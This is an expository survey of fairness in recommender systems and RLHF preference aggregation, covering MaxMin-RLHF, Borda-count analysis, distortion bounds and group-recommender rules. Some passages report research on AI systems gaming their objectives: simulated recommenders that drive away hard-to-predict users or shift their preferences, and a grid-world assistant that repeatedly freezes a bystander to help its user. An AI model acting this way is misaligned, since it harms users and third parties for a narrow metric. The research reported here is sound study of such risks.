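People whom a platform treats badly do not always leave. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) is about an online platform where a disparity between minority drivers and others had shrunk. The disparity could have shrunk because the worst-treated minority drivers quit, so the researchers checked the drivers' profiles again in December 2018 for new reviews. Minority drivers were more likely than others to still be active, and new minority drivers were no more likely to quit than other new drivers. Low turnover does not prove good treatment, since people may stay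 because they have nowhere better to go.

Departures can also change what a community seems to think. In the Reddit discussions studied in *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), 70.5 per cent of users appeared in only one period, and fewer than 1 per cent stayed active for three or more periods in a row. Measured polarisation changed mainly because of who stayed, not because people changed their minds.

The best test of a remedy so far is an experiment on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching service. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) describes how the service used to show recruiters the candidates most likely to lead to a match. This maximised the number of matches but left many people with few or none. Those people were much more likely to leave, while extra matches for successful users did little to keep them.

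The new objective was a headcount rule: reduce the number of users whose recent matches fell below a threshold. In practice, the service raised the ranking of people who had received fewer than three recent messages from recruiters, but only for companies where their predicted chance of a match was above a cut-off. Someone below the cut-off for every company got no extra exposure.

The experiment ran for four weeks from 10 November 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. The odds that a user stopped logging in were 4 per cent lower with the new ranking, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.13) and is consistent with anything from a 10 per cent reduction in the odds to a slight increase. Around 14,000 users appeared to recruiters in both groups, which probably made the difference look smaller than it was. Companies showed no sign of leaving more often. Logging in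 is an imperfect measure of success, because someone who stops may have found a job.

The people who supply a platform's content can leave too. Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025), in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, modelled a video service where creators make more videos if more people see their work, and viewers stay if they like what they find. Always showing each viewer the best current match concentrates attention on a few kinds of creator. The other kinds shrink, later viewers have less to choose from, and in one simulation total viewer welfare ended up lower than with random recommendations. In their linear model, always recommending the best current match is safe if every kind of creator improves equally as its numbers grow. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) also recommends planning for long-run fairness, even if giving a disadvantaged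 group more exposure reduces engagement now.

How much leaving harms someone depends on where else they can go. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, studied several services that each retrain on their own users. People shift towards whichever service predicts them best, and in every stable equilibrium (one that recovers from small disturbances), each group uses a single service. Under mild assumptions, the arrangement with the lowest total loss is a stable equilibrium, although others may be stable too. Retraining, which can drive a minority out when there is only one service, can therefore also give that minority a service that suits it better, but only if a competitor exists and people are free to move.

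### When a recommender gains by changing its users

In the retention models, standard training fits only the users who are present. A system that can detect the later effects of its choices has a further incentive to lose users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, considered a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by getting better at prediction or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict. If some kinds of user are harder to predict, it has an incentive to drive them away.

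Designers often hide that incentive by training the recommender only on its immediate results. Krueger and colleagues showed that a second layer of training can expose it again. They used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In one test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, which lowered its current reward by half a point and raised its reward in the next round by a full point. Programs trained only on the current reward should never cooperate, and without population-based training they almost never did. With it, and with a large population, they often learned to cooperate, because the selection favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier choices.

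The researchers then simulated a news recommender. Users came back more often if they liked the top article and less often if they didn't, and seeing a topic increased their interest in it. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. Some change of this kind was inevitable in the simulation, but population-based training sped it up. Among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy, it also produced larger changes for the same accuracy. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own past effects, largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

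This toy model does not show that any real recommender has pushed out users in this way. But a company that tries several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the highest average rating among remaining users is making a similar selection by hand. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) examine the related incentive to keep the same users but make them easier to satisfy by changing their preferences.

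### Bystanders

A system can affect people whose welfare its objective never included. In a weighted sum, their weight is zero, so the system will accept any loss to them for the smallest gain to its user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a bystander who shares a space with an assistant and its user.

They measured each person's empowerment, or how much information the person's actions give about what happens a few steps later. As with Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, someone who ends up in the same place whatever they do has no empowerment. An assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode, with later steps discounted, is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, which acted at random in the experiments.

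Their main theorem gives a sufficient condition for harm. An action is a trade-off if, compared with the reference, it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. η measures how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions, and ε is the most that the bystander could gain from everything else it does differently. If ηδ is greater than ε, the bystander loses overall. With η = 10 and δ = 0.2, for example, the bystander loses at least 2 from the extra trade-offs, so gains of up to 1.5 elsewhere can't offset the loss. The proof mostly consists of adding up these gains and losses, and the theorem doesn't establish how often assistants meet the condition.

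Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated rooms. A user and a bystander walk to goals on a five-by-five grid, and boxes can block their way. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Each row of the table covers 100 randomly generated layouts and gives the share in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

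| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results for the weaker assistants but very different ones for the stronger, so more capability didn't always mean more harm. When the goal-directed assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, it did so repeatedly as the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the other assistant had less reason to do this because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

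The paper counts any drop in the bystander's empowerment, however small, in its overall range of 27 to 96 per cent. An assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to harm them would score about 50 per cent, so the figures between 43 and 61 per cent don't show that bystanders lose on average. The 96 per cent figure is much stronger evidence that they do. The rates also depend on the layouts. In a separate set of 110 rooms where people had to collect a key, the empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106.

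Whether the assistant has disempowered a bystander also depends on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the assistant leaves them there because freeing them would never help the user. This counts as disempowerment if the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, since it would sometimes free the bystander. If the baseline is no assistant at all, the bystander has lost nothing, so the assistant has failed to help them but hasn't sacrificed them. In another layout, the assistant stays on the bystander's goal, which leaves them worse off than under either baseline.

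Yang and colleagues also tried having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which gives the two equal weight. In the 106 rooms with a key where the original assistant had done harm, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached their goals. Other weights are possible, and with many bystanders the assistant would have to know what actions are open to each of them.

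The people in these experiments are route-planning programs with fixed rules. The bystander doesn't complain, negotiate or learn to avoid the assistant, and the user never tells the assistant to let someone past. Real people do all of these things, which could make lasting harm rarer than it is on the grid. But a real bystander has no account to close, so the harm wouldn't show up in the developer's retention figures.

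## Language models trained on many people's preferences

Developers train much of a language model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, which scores any response, and then trains the language model to write responses that score well. Annotators disagree, but the reward model gives each response only one score, so fitting it combines their preferences even if nobody has chosen a rule for doing so.

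### How pooling becomes averaging

The usual reward model follows a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, in which the chance that an annotator picks response y over response z depends on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a response that leads by 1 has a 73 per cent chance. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

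Suppose the annotators fall into groups. Group u supplies a share η(u) of the comparisons, and its members pick y over z with probability p_u. In the pooled data, y then beats z at the rate

p = η(1)p₁ + η(2)p₂ + …

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that the best-fitting reward model reproduces this weighted mixture of the groups' preferences if the model can represent it. Each group's weight depends on how many comparisons it supplied, which need not match its share of users or how much it has at stake.

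*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Some of the feedback compares answers that mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, with answers that don't. Suppose 80 per cent of the feedback comes from high-income students, who each lose 1 unit of welfare from reading about a grant they can't get, and 20 per cent comes from low-income students, who each gain 50. For every 100 students, mentioning the grant gains 1,000 units and loses 80, so it is much better under the sum rule. But if all the students choose the answer that suits them, 80 per cent of the comparisons go against mentioning the grant, and the reward model scores leaving it out higher by ln(0.8/0.2),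 or about 1.4. The difference in scores would be the same if each low-income student gained 5,000 units.

Training can then make the model give the majority's preferred response almost every time. In the standard method, a score difference of d multiplies the original model's odds of giving one response over another by e^(kd), where k measures how strongly the developer optimises. If the original model mentioned the grant half the time, then at k = 1 the trained model mentions it 20 per cent of the time, in line with the votes. At k = 5, the odds against mentioning it are 4⁵ (1,024) to 1, so low-income students see it about once in a thousand answers. Compared with the original model, the trained model sacrifices these students to spare the others a minor annoyance.

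### The pooled fit as a Borda count

With more than two responses, the best-fitting reward model predicts an average win rate for each response that equals its average win rate in the data, because otherwise raising or lowering the response's score would improve the fit. The predicted average rises with the score, so the model gives higher scores to responses with higher average win rates rather than simply following the majority. This holds if the data are plentiful and the model can give each response any score.

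Ranking options by their average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that RLHF's reward models rank options this way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematical identity behind this result back through Bradley and Terry to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

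| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest Borda score. Choosing B spares 40 people their last choice and gives the other 60 their second. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broad acceptability over depth of support, and they report the classic complaint that it rewards bland compromises.

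The protection for the 40 is fragile because it depends on which candidates are included. Without C, which nobody prefers to B, A would win by 60 to 40. A would also win if the candidates included four near-identical versions of it, since each version would average 54 per cent and B 52. The second case matters for language models because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and how many end up in the data depends largely on how the developer samples and filters them.

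Developers also often replace each set of votes with the majority's choice before fitting, to remove what they regard as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to one that counts majority victories. A wins two of those and B only one, so A is chosen and 40 people get their worst response. Even without this step, A wins if the 60 annotators who like A falsely report that C is better than B, because B's average then drops to 40 per cent.

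The Borda count puts people on a common scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that each person contributes a response's percentile in their own ranking of all the candidates. Nobody can gain influence by reporting welfare in smaller units, so Nozick's utility monster gets no special treatment, but neither does a low-income student with a real gain of 50. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from comparisons of this kind, however many it collects.

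### How far the average can fall

That result assumes people always choose the response they prefer. Real annotators are less consistent, and someone with a strong preference probably chooses more reliably than someone who hardly cares. If so, vote shares contain some information about how strong people's preferences are. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much this helps. In their model, each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and a person picks the better of two responses with probability σ(βd), where d is the difference in utility and β measures how reliably people choose. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

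Suppose β is 5. A minority gets 1 unit of utility from response A and nothing from B, while everyone else gets 0.1 from B and nothing from A. Members of the minority choose A 99 per cent of the time, and the others choose B only 62 per cent of the time. If the minority makes up 19.9 per cent of the population, the votes split evenly, yet A's average utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. With a slightly smaller minority, B wins the vote even though A's average utility is still more than twice B's.

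Gölz and colleagues extend this to many responses like B, so that a method can find A only by luck. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It drops the reward model and looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. (The name refers to Nash's work on games and has nothing to do with the Nash product.) For RLHF the worst case lies between roughly β and a bound that grows with β², as long as training can move the model anywhere.

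In practice, developers limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10 and almost everyone gets 1 unit of benefit from response Z, 0.1 from X and nothing from Y, while two people in 10,000 get 1 from Y and nothing from the others. The original model hardly ever writes Z and the limit stops it from learning to, so the choice is between X and Y. X gives people 500 times as much benefit as Y on average. But if Z appears in the comparisons more than 21,000 times as often as X or Y, the scores of X and Y depend almost entirely on how often people prefer each to Z. People choose Y over Z slightly more often than they choose X over Z, because of the few who benefit from Y. RLHF therefore trains the model to write Y, which benefits those few at the expense of nearly everyone else.

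The example needs a huge mismatch between the responses that annotators compared and those the model can write. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, examines that mismatch. If the compared responses come from the original model and the developer caps extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β, as Nash learning's does. The paper's subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", which seems fair under those conditions.

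Low distortion means only that average welfare is acceptable. When students vote consistently about the Pell Grant, Nash learning always leaves it out, because 80 per cent of them prefer it left out. The bound on distortion allows this because the bound grows without limit as people's choices become more consistent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each response. A developer can then see which responses people disagree about, or train on a low point in the range, which comes close to maximin over whatever made the annotators differ. They tested this on a dataset where half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. With one version of their method, using the bottom of the range cut this to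 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 per cent. The experiment didn't test a case where one person had to lose for another to gain, because the conflict was between two labelling instructions.

### MaxMin-RLHF

In 2024 Chakraborty and colleagues applied maximin to groups of annotators. They first proved a lower bound on how much worse a group does under a single reward model than under a model trained for that group alone. They call this an impossibility result. The bound is proportional to ε(1 − η), where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and η is its share of the feedback. The bound depends mostly on distinctiveness, since cutting a group's share from 20 per cent to 1 per cent raises 1 − η only from 0.80 to 0.99.

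Their method doesn't need to know in advance who belongs to which group.

1. Start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices.
2. Refit each reward model to its own annotators, then reassign them, and repeat until the groups settle.
3. Train the language model in rounds. In each round, find the group with the lowest expected reward and update the model to raise that group's reward.

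The third step, like any use of maximin, requires comparing levels of welfare. Reward models fitted to people's choices don't provide a basis for this comparison, because adding 10 to every score in one group's model doesn't change its predictions.

The main tests used Tulu2-7B, an open language model. GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different tastes. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of the two groups in the training data and measured how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. They then trained language models and used GPT-4 to judge, on 50 prompts, how often each group would prefer them to the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the figures for one pair of groups.

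| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | separate models | separate models | 57.5% | 60.0% |

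At 2:1, the single model already predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss. At 10:1, it predicted them wrongly 58 per cent of the time, so training on it tended to push the language model away from what the minority wanted. The minority's win rate was 15 percentage points higher with MaxMin-RLHF than with the single model at 10:1.

The majority lost almost nothing under MaxMin-RLHF. On all three pairs of groups, its win rate was within about one point of its best result with a single reward model, a difference too small to mean much on 50 prompts. The tests therefore show that a pooled reward model can neglect a minority needlessly, but they don't measure how much maximin harms the other groups when helping the worst-off group conflicts with their interests. An earlier test with the small model GPT-2 also lacked this conflict, because one group wanted positive film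 reviews, the other wanted short ones, and a short positive review satisfies both.

### Why the largest loss is a poor target

Group Robust Preference Optimization, a related method also from 2024, trains the language model without a reward model. It gives the model the user's group as input and minimises the largest of the groups' losses. A group's loss measures how badly the model predicts that group's choices, and guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69.

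Suppose the members of one group contradict each other so often that no model can get their loss below 0.65, while a second group's loss could be as low as 0.20. The largest loss is 0.65 whether the second group's loss is 0.20 or 0.64, so the objective gives no credit for learning the second group's preferences well. If the groups compete for the model's limited capacity, training will raise the second group's loss from 0.20 to 0.64 to lower the first group's from 0.66 to 0.65. Maximin had the same fault when Cy gained almost nothing from an hour, but here the group with the largest loss may be hard to predict rather than badly served.

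In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (October 2026), Brodkey, Tamez and Roth therefore compare each group's outcome with the best that group could get. Their benchmark is the single mix of responses that would give the group's members the highest average utility. In the example, the second group would be far from its benchmark, however poorly the first group was doing.

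Their algorithm, GLHF, keeps a separate mix of responses for each group. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted blend of their mixes, and each comparison the user makes updates all of those mixes. With enough data, GLHF achieves the optimal distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, even when groups overlap. If all members of a group have the same favourite response, and the limits on training allow it, the group's distortion approaches 1, the level at which the group does as well as its benchmark. The error depends on how many comparisons come from the group, so a group with 1 per cent of users needs about ten times as much total data as one with 10 per cent.

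The researchers tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. The algorithms learned from one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers measured welfare with other people's actual ratings. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 different characters.

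| Method | Distortion of worst group, coffee | Distortion of worst group, sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF, using group membership | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF, one mix for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.28 means the group's own best mix would have given it 28 per cent more welfare. In the coffee test, the worst group did better with a coffee chosen at random than with either method that learned one mix for everyone. Those methods raised the population's average welfare but lowered it for several groups. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a sample of the data, so other groupings might show a smaller difference.

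### People inside groups

A group's average can be good even when one member does badly. Suppose a response gives nine members 1 unit each and takes 5 from the tenth. The group's average is 0.4, so a rule that protects group averages allows the response and sacrifices the tenth member. Brodkey and colleagues' benchmark is also an average, so if the best mix for the group sacrifices one of its members, GLHF can match the benchmark and sacrifice the same person. MaxMin-RLHF still places an annotator who fits neither group well in one of them, and the model then protects that group's typical tastes rather than the annotator's.

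Dividing people into smaller groups helps up to a point. But ten yes-or-no characteristics already define 1,024 groups, and many would contain too few people to learn from.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues work with individuals instead. They describe each possible response by a list of features and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. They can then summarize a trained model's effect on everyone with one list of numbers, called its impact. Each number is the amount of a feature that the model's choices deliver, compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. This lets the researchers calculate whom a training method harms and how much one person's participation changes each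 other person's welfare.

Within this framework, a model trained by RLHF has the same expected effect as following the choice of a randomly picked annotator on each question. This matches the chatbot at k = 1, which mentioned the grant as often as people voted for it. Stronger optimisation moves the model beyond this proportional matching. Even following a random annotator can score very badly under the sum rule, because the annotator will usually come from a large majority with a faint preference rather than from the few people with a great deal at stake.

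They then maximise total welfare subject to a floor for each person. A floor of zero means that nobody does worse than with random choices, and it is always possible because a model that chooses at random meets it. Maximising with a floor is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum that gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. The extra weight is always just large enough to prevent that, whereas the penalty for shortfalls discussed earlier could be too small to protect someone like Cy.

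This approach was applied to the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses. Maximising total welfare, RLHF and following a random annotator each harmed some people. Floors on individual welfare removed the harm, but higher floors reduced average welfare more. Most of that reduction came from a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with almost everyone else's. Floors can also be set for groups, but these protect only the group's average, so the tenth member in the example would still need an individual floor.

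In this dataset and three others, on kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems, following a random annotator lost only a limited part of the highest possible total. Cases where a few people had much at stake and a majority was mildly opposed did not generally arise. That is reassuring, but the researchers inferred the strength of each person's preferences from how consistently they chose, so a low-income student who always votes for information about the grant and a high-income student who always votes against it would appear to have equally strong preferences.

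### Choosing whom to ask

All these methods start from comparisons already collected, but a developer can also decide whose preferences to learn more accurately. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who uses an AI to predict most people's choices and can collect real answers for only a fifth of the comparisons. The AI predicts some people's preferences better than others', so the developer has to decide where real answers would help most.

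They give each person i a number Uᵢ, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent that person in the training data. Their algorithm, WAPA, then repeatedly picks the comparison with the highest value of

(expected improvement) × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + 0.5)^(ρ−1)

Here wᵢ is a weight that the developer chooses. The parameter ρ acts like p in a power mean, so lower values favour people whose current labels are poor.

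Tests of WAPA used synthetic characters with known preferences. Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the characters, with ρ at 1, raised that group's label quality by 9 to 10 percentage points. The group took more than a third of the budget, and label quality fell both on average and for the worst-represented tenth. Changing ρ from 1 to −5, with equal weights, raised quality for the worst-represented tenth by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. This small gain is not very surprising, because the worst tenth started at about 77 per cent in a typical collection, close to the average of 82. With those figures, even ρ = −5 makes an improvement for the worst tenth count only about 25 per cent more than the same improvement for an average character.

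These trade-offs almost disappeared once the researchers trained language models on the labels. Across four settings of the weights and ρ, each measure of how well the models predicted people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 points. WAPA beat random selection by at least 0.37 points, so finding the labels most likely to be wrong mattered more than the choice of welfare rule. With real answers for a fifth of the comparisons, WAPA achieved 75 to 86 per cent of the average improvement that real answers for all of them would have brought.

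Uᵢ measures how accurately the data represent someone, not how well the model serves them. In the Pell Grant example, every label was already correct, but a model trained on the pooled votes still left the grant out.

### Personalised models

If an answer affects only the person who reads it, there may be no need to combine preferences. Brodkey and colleagues describe two equally common types of user who prefer different responses. Each type gets 1 unit from its preferred response and nothing from the other. Any single mix of the two responses gives an average of 0.5, while a model that knows each user's type can give everyone 1. GLHF outperforms the methods that learn one mix for everyone because it uses this knowledge of users' types. For questions of taste, such as how long or how technical an answer should be, personalising seems clearly better than any of the aggregation rules.

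Personalisation can't settle decisions that several people share. A kidney goes to one patient whatever the others prefer, and a rule about what a model refuses to help with affects people other than the user. Personalised models also need information about the user when they answer. GLHF requires the user's group membership during use as well as in training. A new user, or one who prefers not to reveal their income, may get answers meant for somebody else.

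Personalising a model also doesn't give it information about how much each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose the admissions chatbot estimates a 5 per cent chance that a student comes from a low-income family. If it gives the answer the student would most probably choose, it leaves out the Pell Grant. But a low-income student would gain 50 units from a mention of the grant, while any other student would lose 1. Mentioning it therefore has an expected gain of 0.05 × 50, or 2.5 units, and an expected loss of 0.95, so it is worth mentioning whenever the chance is above about 2 per cent. The chatbot can't calculate this from students' votes alone, because votes don't record the sizes of the gain and the loss.

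## Recommender systems for groups and for platforms

A streaming service can suggest a different film to each person who watches alone, but people watching together need one film for the whole group. Researchers who build group recommenders call maximax "most pleasure", the sum rule "average" or "additive", and maximin "least misery". Another rule, "average without misery", averages ratings only for films that nobody rates below a cut-off.

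Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy rate four films from 1 to 10.

| Film | Ana | Ben | Cy | Sum | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 10 | 4 | 2 | 16 | Most pleasure |
| Comedy | 9 | 9 | 3 | 21 | Average |
| Documentary | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | Least misery |
| Musical | 5 | 8 | 6 | 19 | Average without misery, cut-off 4 |

The thriller is the film Ben and Cy like least. The comedy gives Cy a 3, when two other films would have given him a 6. The documentary is better for Cy, but Ana and Ben each lose 3 points compared with the comedy. The musical is Ana's lowest-rated film, and the cut-off doesn't exclude it because her rating of 5 is high enough to pass.

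The rule picks the comedy at a cut-off of 3, the musical at 4 or 5, and the documentary at 6. At 7, no film is left.

*Group modeling*, Masthoff's 2004 study of television for groups, describes three early systems that used such rules. One, PolyLens, recommended films by least misery, on the theory that a small group is only as happy as its least happy member. Another, Intrigue, a guide for tourist parties, used an average that gave more weight to children and disabled people.

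MusicFX chose the radio station in a company gym. It converted members' ratings to a scale from 0 to 4, squared them and applied average without misery, which excludes any station that someone rated below a cut-off. Squaring favours stations that divide people, because ratings of 4 and 2 score 20, while two ratings of 3 score 18. The cut-off limited the harm, and the system drew at random from the top few stations so that the same one didn't always win.

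### What people choose for a group

Masthoff asked 39 computing students to choose video clips for three invented viewers, John, Adam and Mary. The students saw each viewer's ratings of ten clips and said which they would show if there was time for one clip, two clips, and so on up to seven. John and Mary gave clip A a 10, and Adam gave it a 1.

Seven students made exactly the choices that the average rule gives, five matched least misery and five matched average without misery. Another six matched least misery almost to the end. These rules give many of the same early choices, so a match doesn't prove that a student was applying one of them. For 21 of the students, Adam was described as an 81-year-old grandfather, but this made no significant difference to their choices.

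Ten students broke the Pareto condition. Eight of them chose clip G, which John, Adam and Mary rated 6, 6 and 5, before clip D, which they rated 6, 9 and 7. None of the three preferred G, and two of the students explained that they had looked at the gaps between the ratings. They were levelling down, although no formula required it.

In a second experiment, 22 academic staff imagined watching a sequence of clips with two friends and rated how satisfied each of the three would be, from 1 to 7. Only seven or eight of the staff rated each sequence. The sequences from four of the rules all included clips D, E, F, H and J and differed only in the sixth clip.

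| Rule | Sixth clip | Ratings of that clip (John, Adam, Mary) | Total ratings for all six clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least misery | G | 6, 6, 5 | 47, 48, 41 |
| Average without misery | B | 4, 9, 5 | 45, 51, 41 |
| Product of ratings | I | 10, 3, 7 | 51, 45, 43 |
| Average | A | 10, 1, 10 | 51, 43, 46 |

Least misery did badly. The judges thought that Mary would be much less satisfied than John or Adam, and many gave low marks because a favourite clip was missing. After the five shared clips, Mary has 36 points, John 41 and Adam 42. But least misery is applied to each clip separately, so the sixth clip it picks is the one that nobody hates, which gives Mary only 5 more points. Leximin applied to the totals would choose clip A instead, although Adam can't stand it. One of the students in the first experiment had reasoned the same way: "Mary seems to lose out in most clips, so A is for her".

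The product of ratings was the only rule whose sequence got at least 4 from every judge for every viewer, and Masthoff considered it the most promising. But the product depends on where the scale starts. With the four films above, it picks the comedy over the musical, by 243 to 240. If the scale ran from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, with each rating one point lower, it would pick the musical, by 140 to 128.

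The judges' answers also fitted better when the gap between 9 and 10 counted for more than the gap between 6 and 7, which suggested that points don't count equally across the scale. Masthoff tried a scale on which a 10 becomes 25, a 6 becomes 1 and a 1 becomes −25. On that scale, clip A totals 25 and clip D totals 21, whereas D leads by 22 to 21 on the raw ratings. A system that picks the option with the highest sum of raw ratings may therefore not maximise total satisfaction.

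### Whether people understand the rule

Someone who keeps losing under a rule can object more effectively if they understand it. Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, ran a randomised trial with 271 people to see whether explanations help. Participants saw invented groups of five friends choosing a restaurant, in which one friend's tastes differed from everyone else's. The recommendation came from the average, least misery or approval voting, which counts how many members rate a restaurant above 3 out of 5. Each participant got no explanation, a sentence, or a sentence with a chart.

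The explanations had no significant effect on how well people thought they understood the system (p = 0.10) or on how well they did on test questions (p = 0.23). The choice of rule significantly affected both. People who saw least misery answered more questions correctly than people who saw approval voting, and people who saw the average felt they understood more.

Average accuracy was 72 per cent, but only a little over 50 per cent on questions about which change to a scenario would alter the recommendation. These questions matter most to the friend with unusual tastes, who may want to know what would have to change for a different restaurant to be recommended.

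### Choosing the rule case by case

No single rule suits every group. The "most pleasure" rule does little harm when everyone has similar tastes, but in a group split into two subgroups with opposing tastes, it can please one and ignore the other. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, therefore had a language model choose among six rules for each group.

They fine-tuned OLMo 3, a small open model, on 890 human assessments of group recommendations, along with explanations of the human scores that a larger model wrote. For a new group, the system generates each rule's recommendation. The model then scores each recommendation five times for fairness, satisfaction and likely agreement, and the system presents the one with the highest average score.

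The researchers tested this by asking 284 people to judge restaurant recommendations for invented groups of five friends. Each participant saw recommendations from only one method. In the scenario, the friends had already been to the top three restaurants on the list, so participants judged the fourth. The table gives average scores on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Method | Fairness | Satisfaction | Agreement |
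|---|---|---|---|
| Language model picks the rule | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Members choose in turn | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Approval voting | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Testing three outcomes lowered the threshold for significance to 0.017. The overall differences between methods were significant for agreement (p = 0.012) but not for satisfaction (p = 0.032) or fairness (p = 0.068). The overlap in the friends' tastes had a far larger effect than the method.

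The best evidence for switching between rules comes from groups with two camps, where people judged the model's choices significantly fairer than those made by averaging or approval voting. But the study included only four such groups, and the model used a different rule for each. Across all 16 groups, it used averaging six times and turn-taking four times, so its choices were often the same as a fixed rule's.

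The participants were outsiders, as were the people whose assessments trained the model. A system built this way maximises the predicted approval of outsiders. If they underestimate how much a lone vegetarian minds a steakhouse, the model will learn to underestimate it too.

Another approach is to learn how people behave in groups. Mokhtari and Smits (2026), in *A Flexible Recommendation System for Individuals and Groups*, compare what each person chooses alone with what they choose in company and classify some people as adaptable. In most groups, the system shortlists options by applying least misery to the members who aren't adaptable, then ranks the shortlist largely by the average preferences of those who are.

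In the largest of three synthetic datasets, this method put a suitable film in the top 20 for 88 per cent of new groups, compared with 79 per cent for the average and 53 per cent for least misery. In the smallest dataset, where there was little history to learn from, taking the highest individual score did better. The researchers' synthetic data contained the types of people that their method looks for, which makes success more likely.

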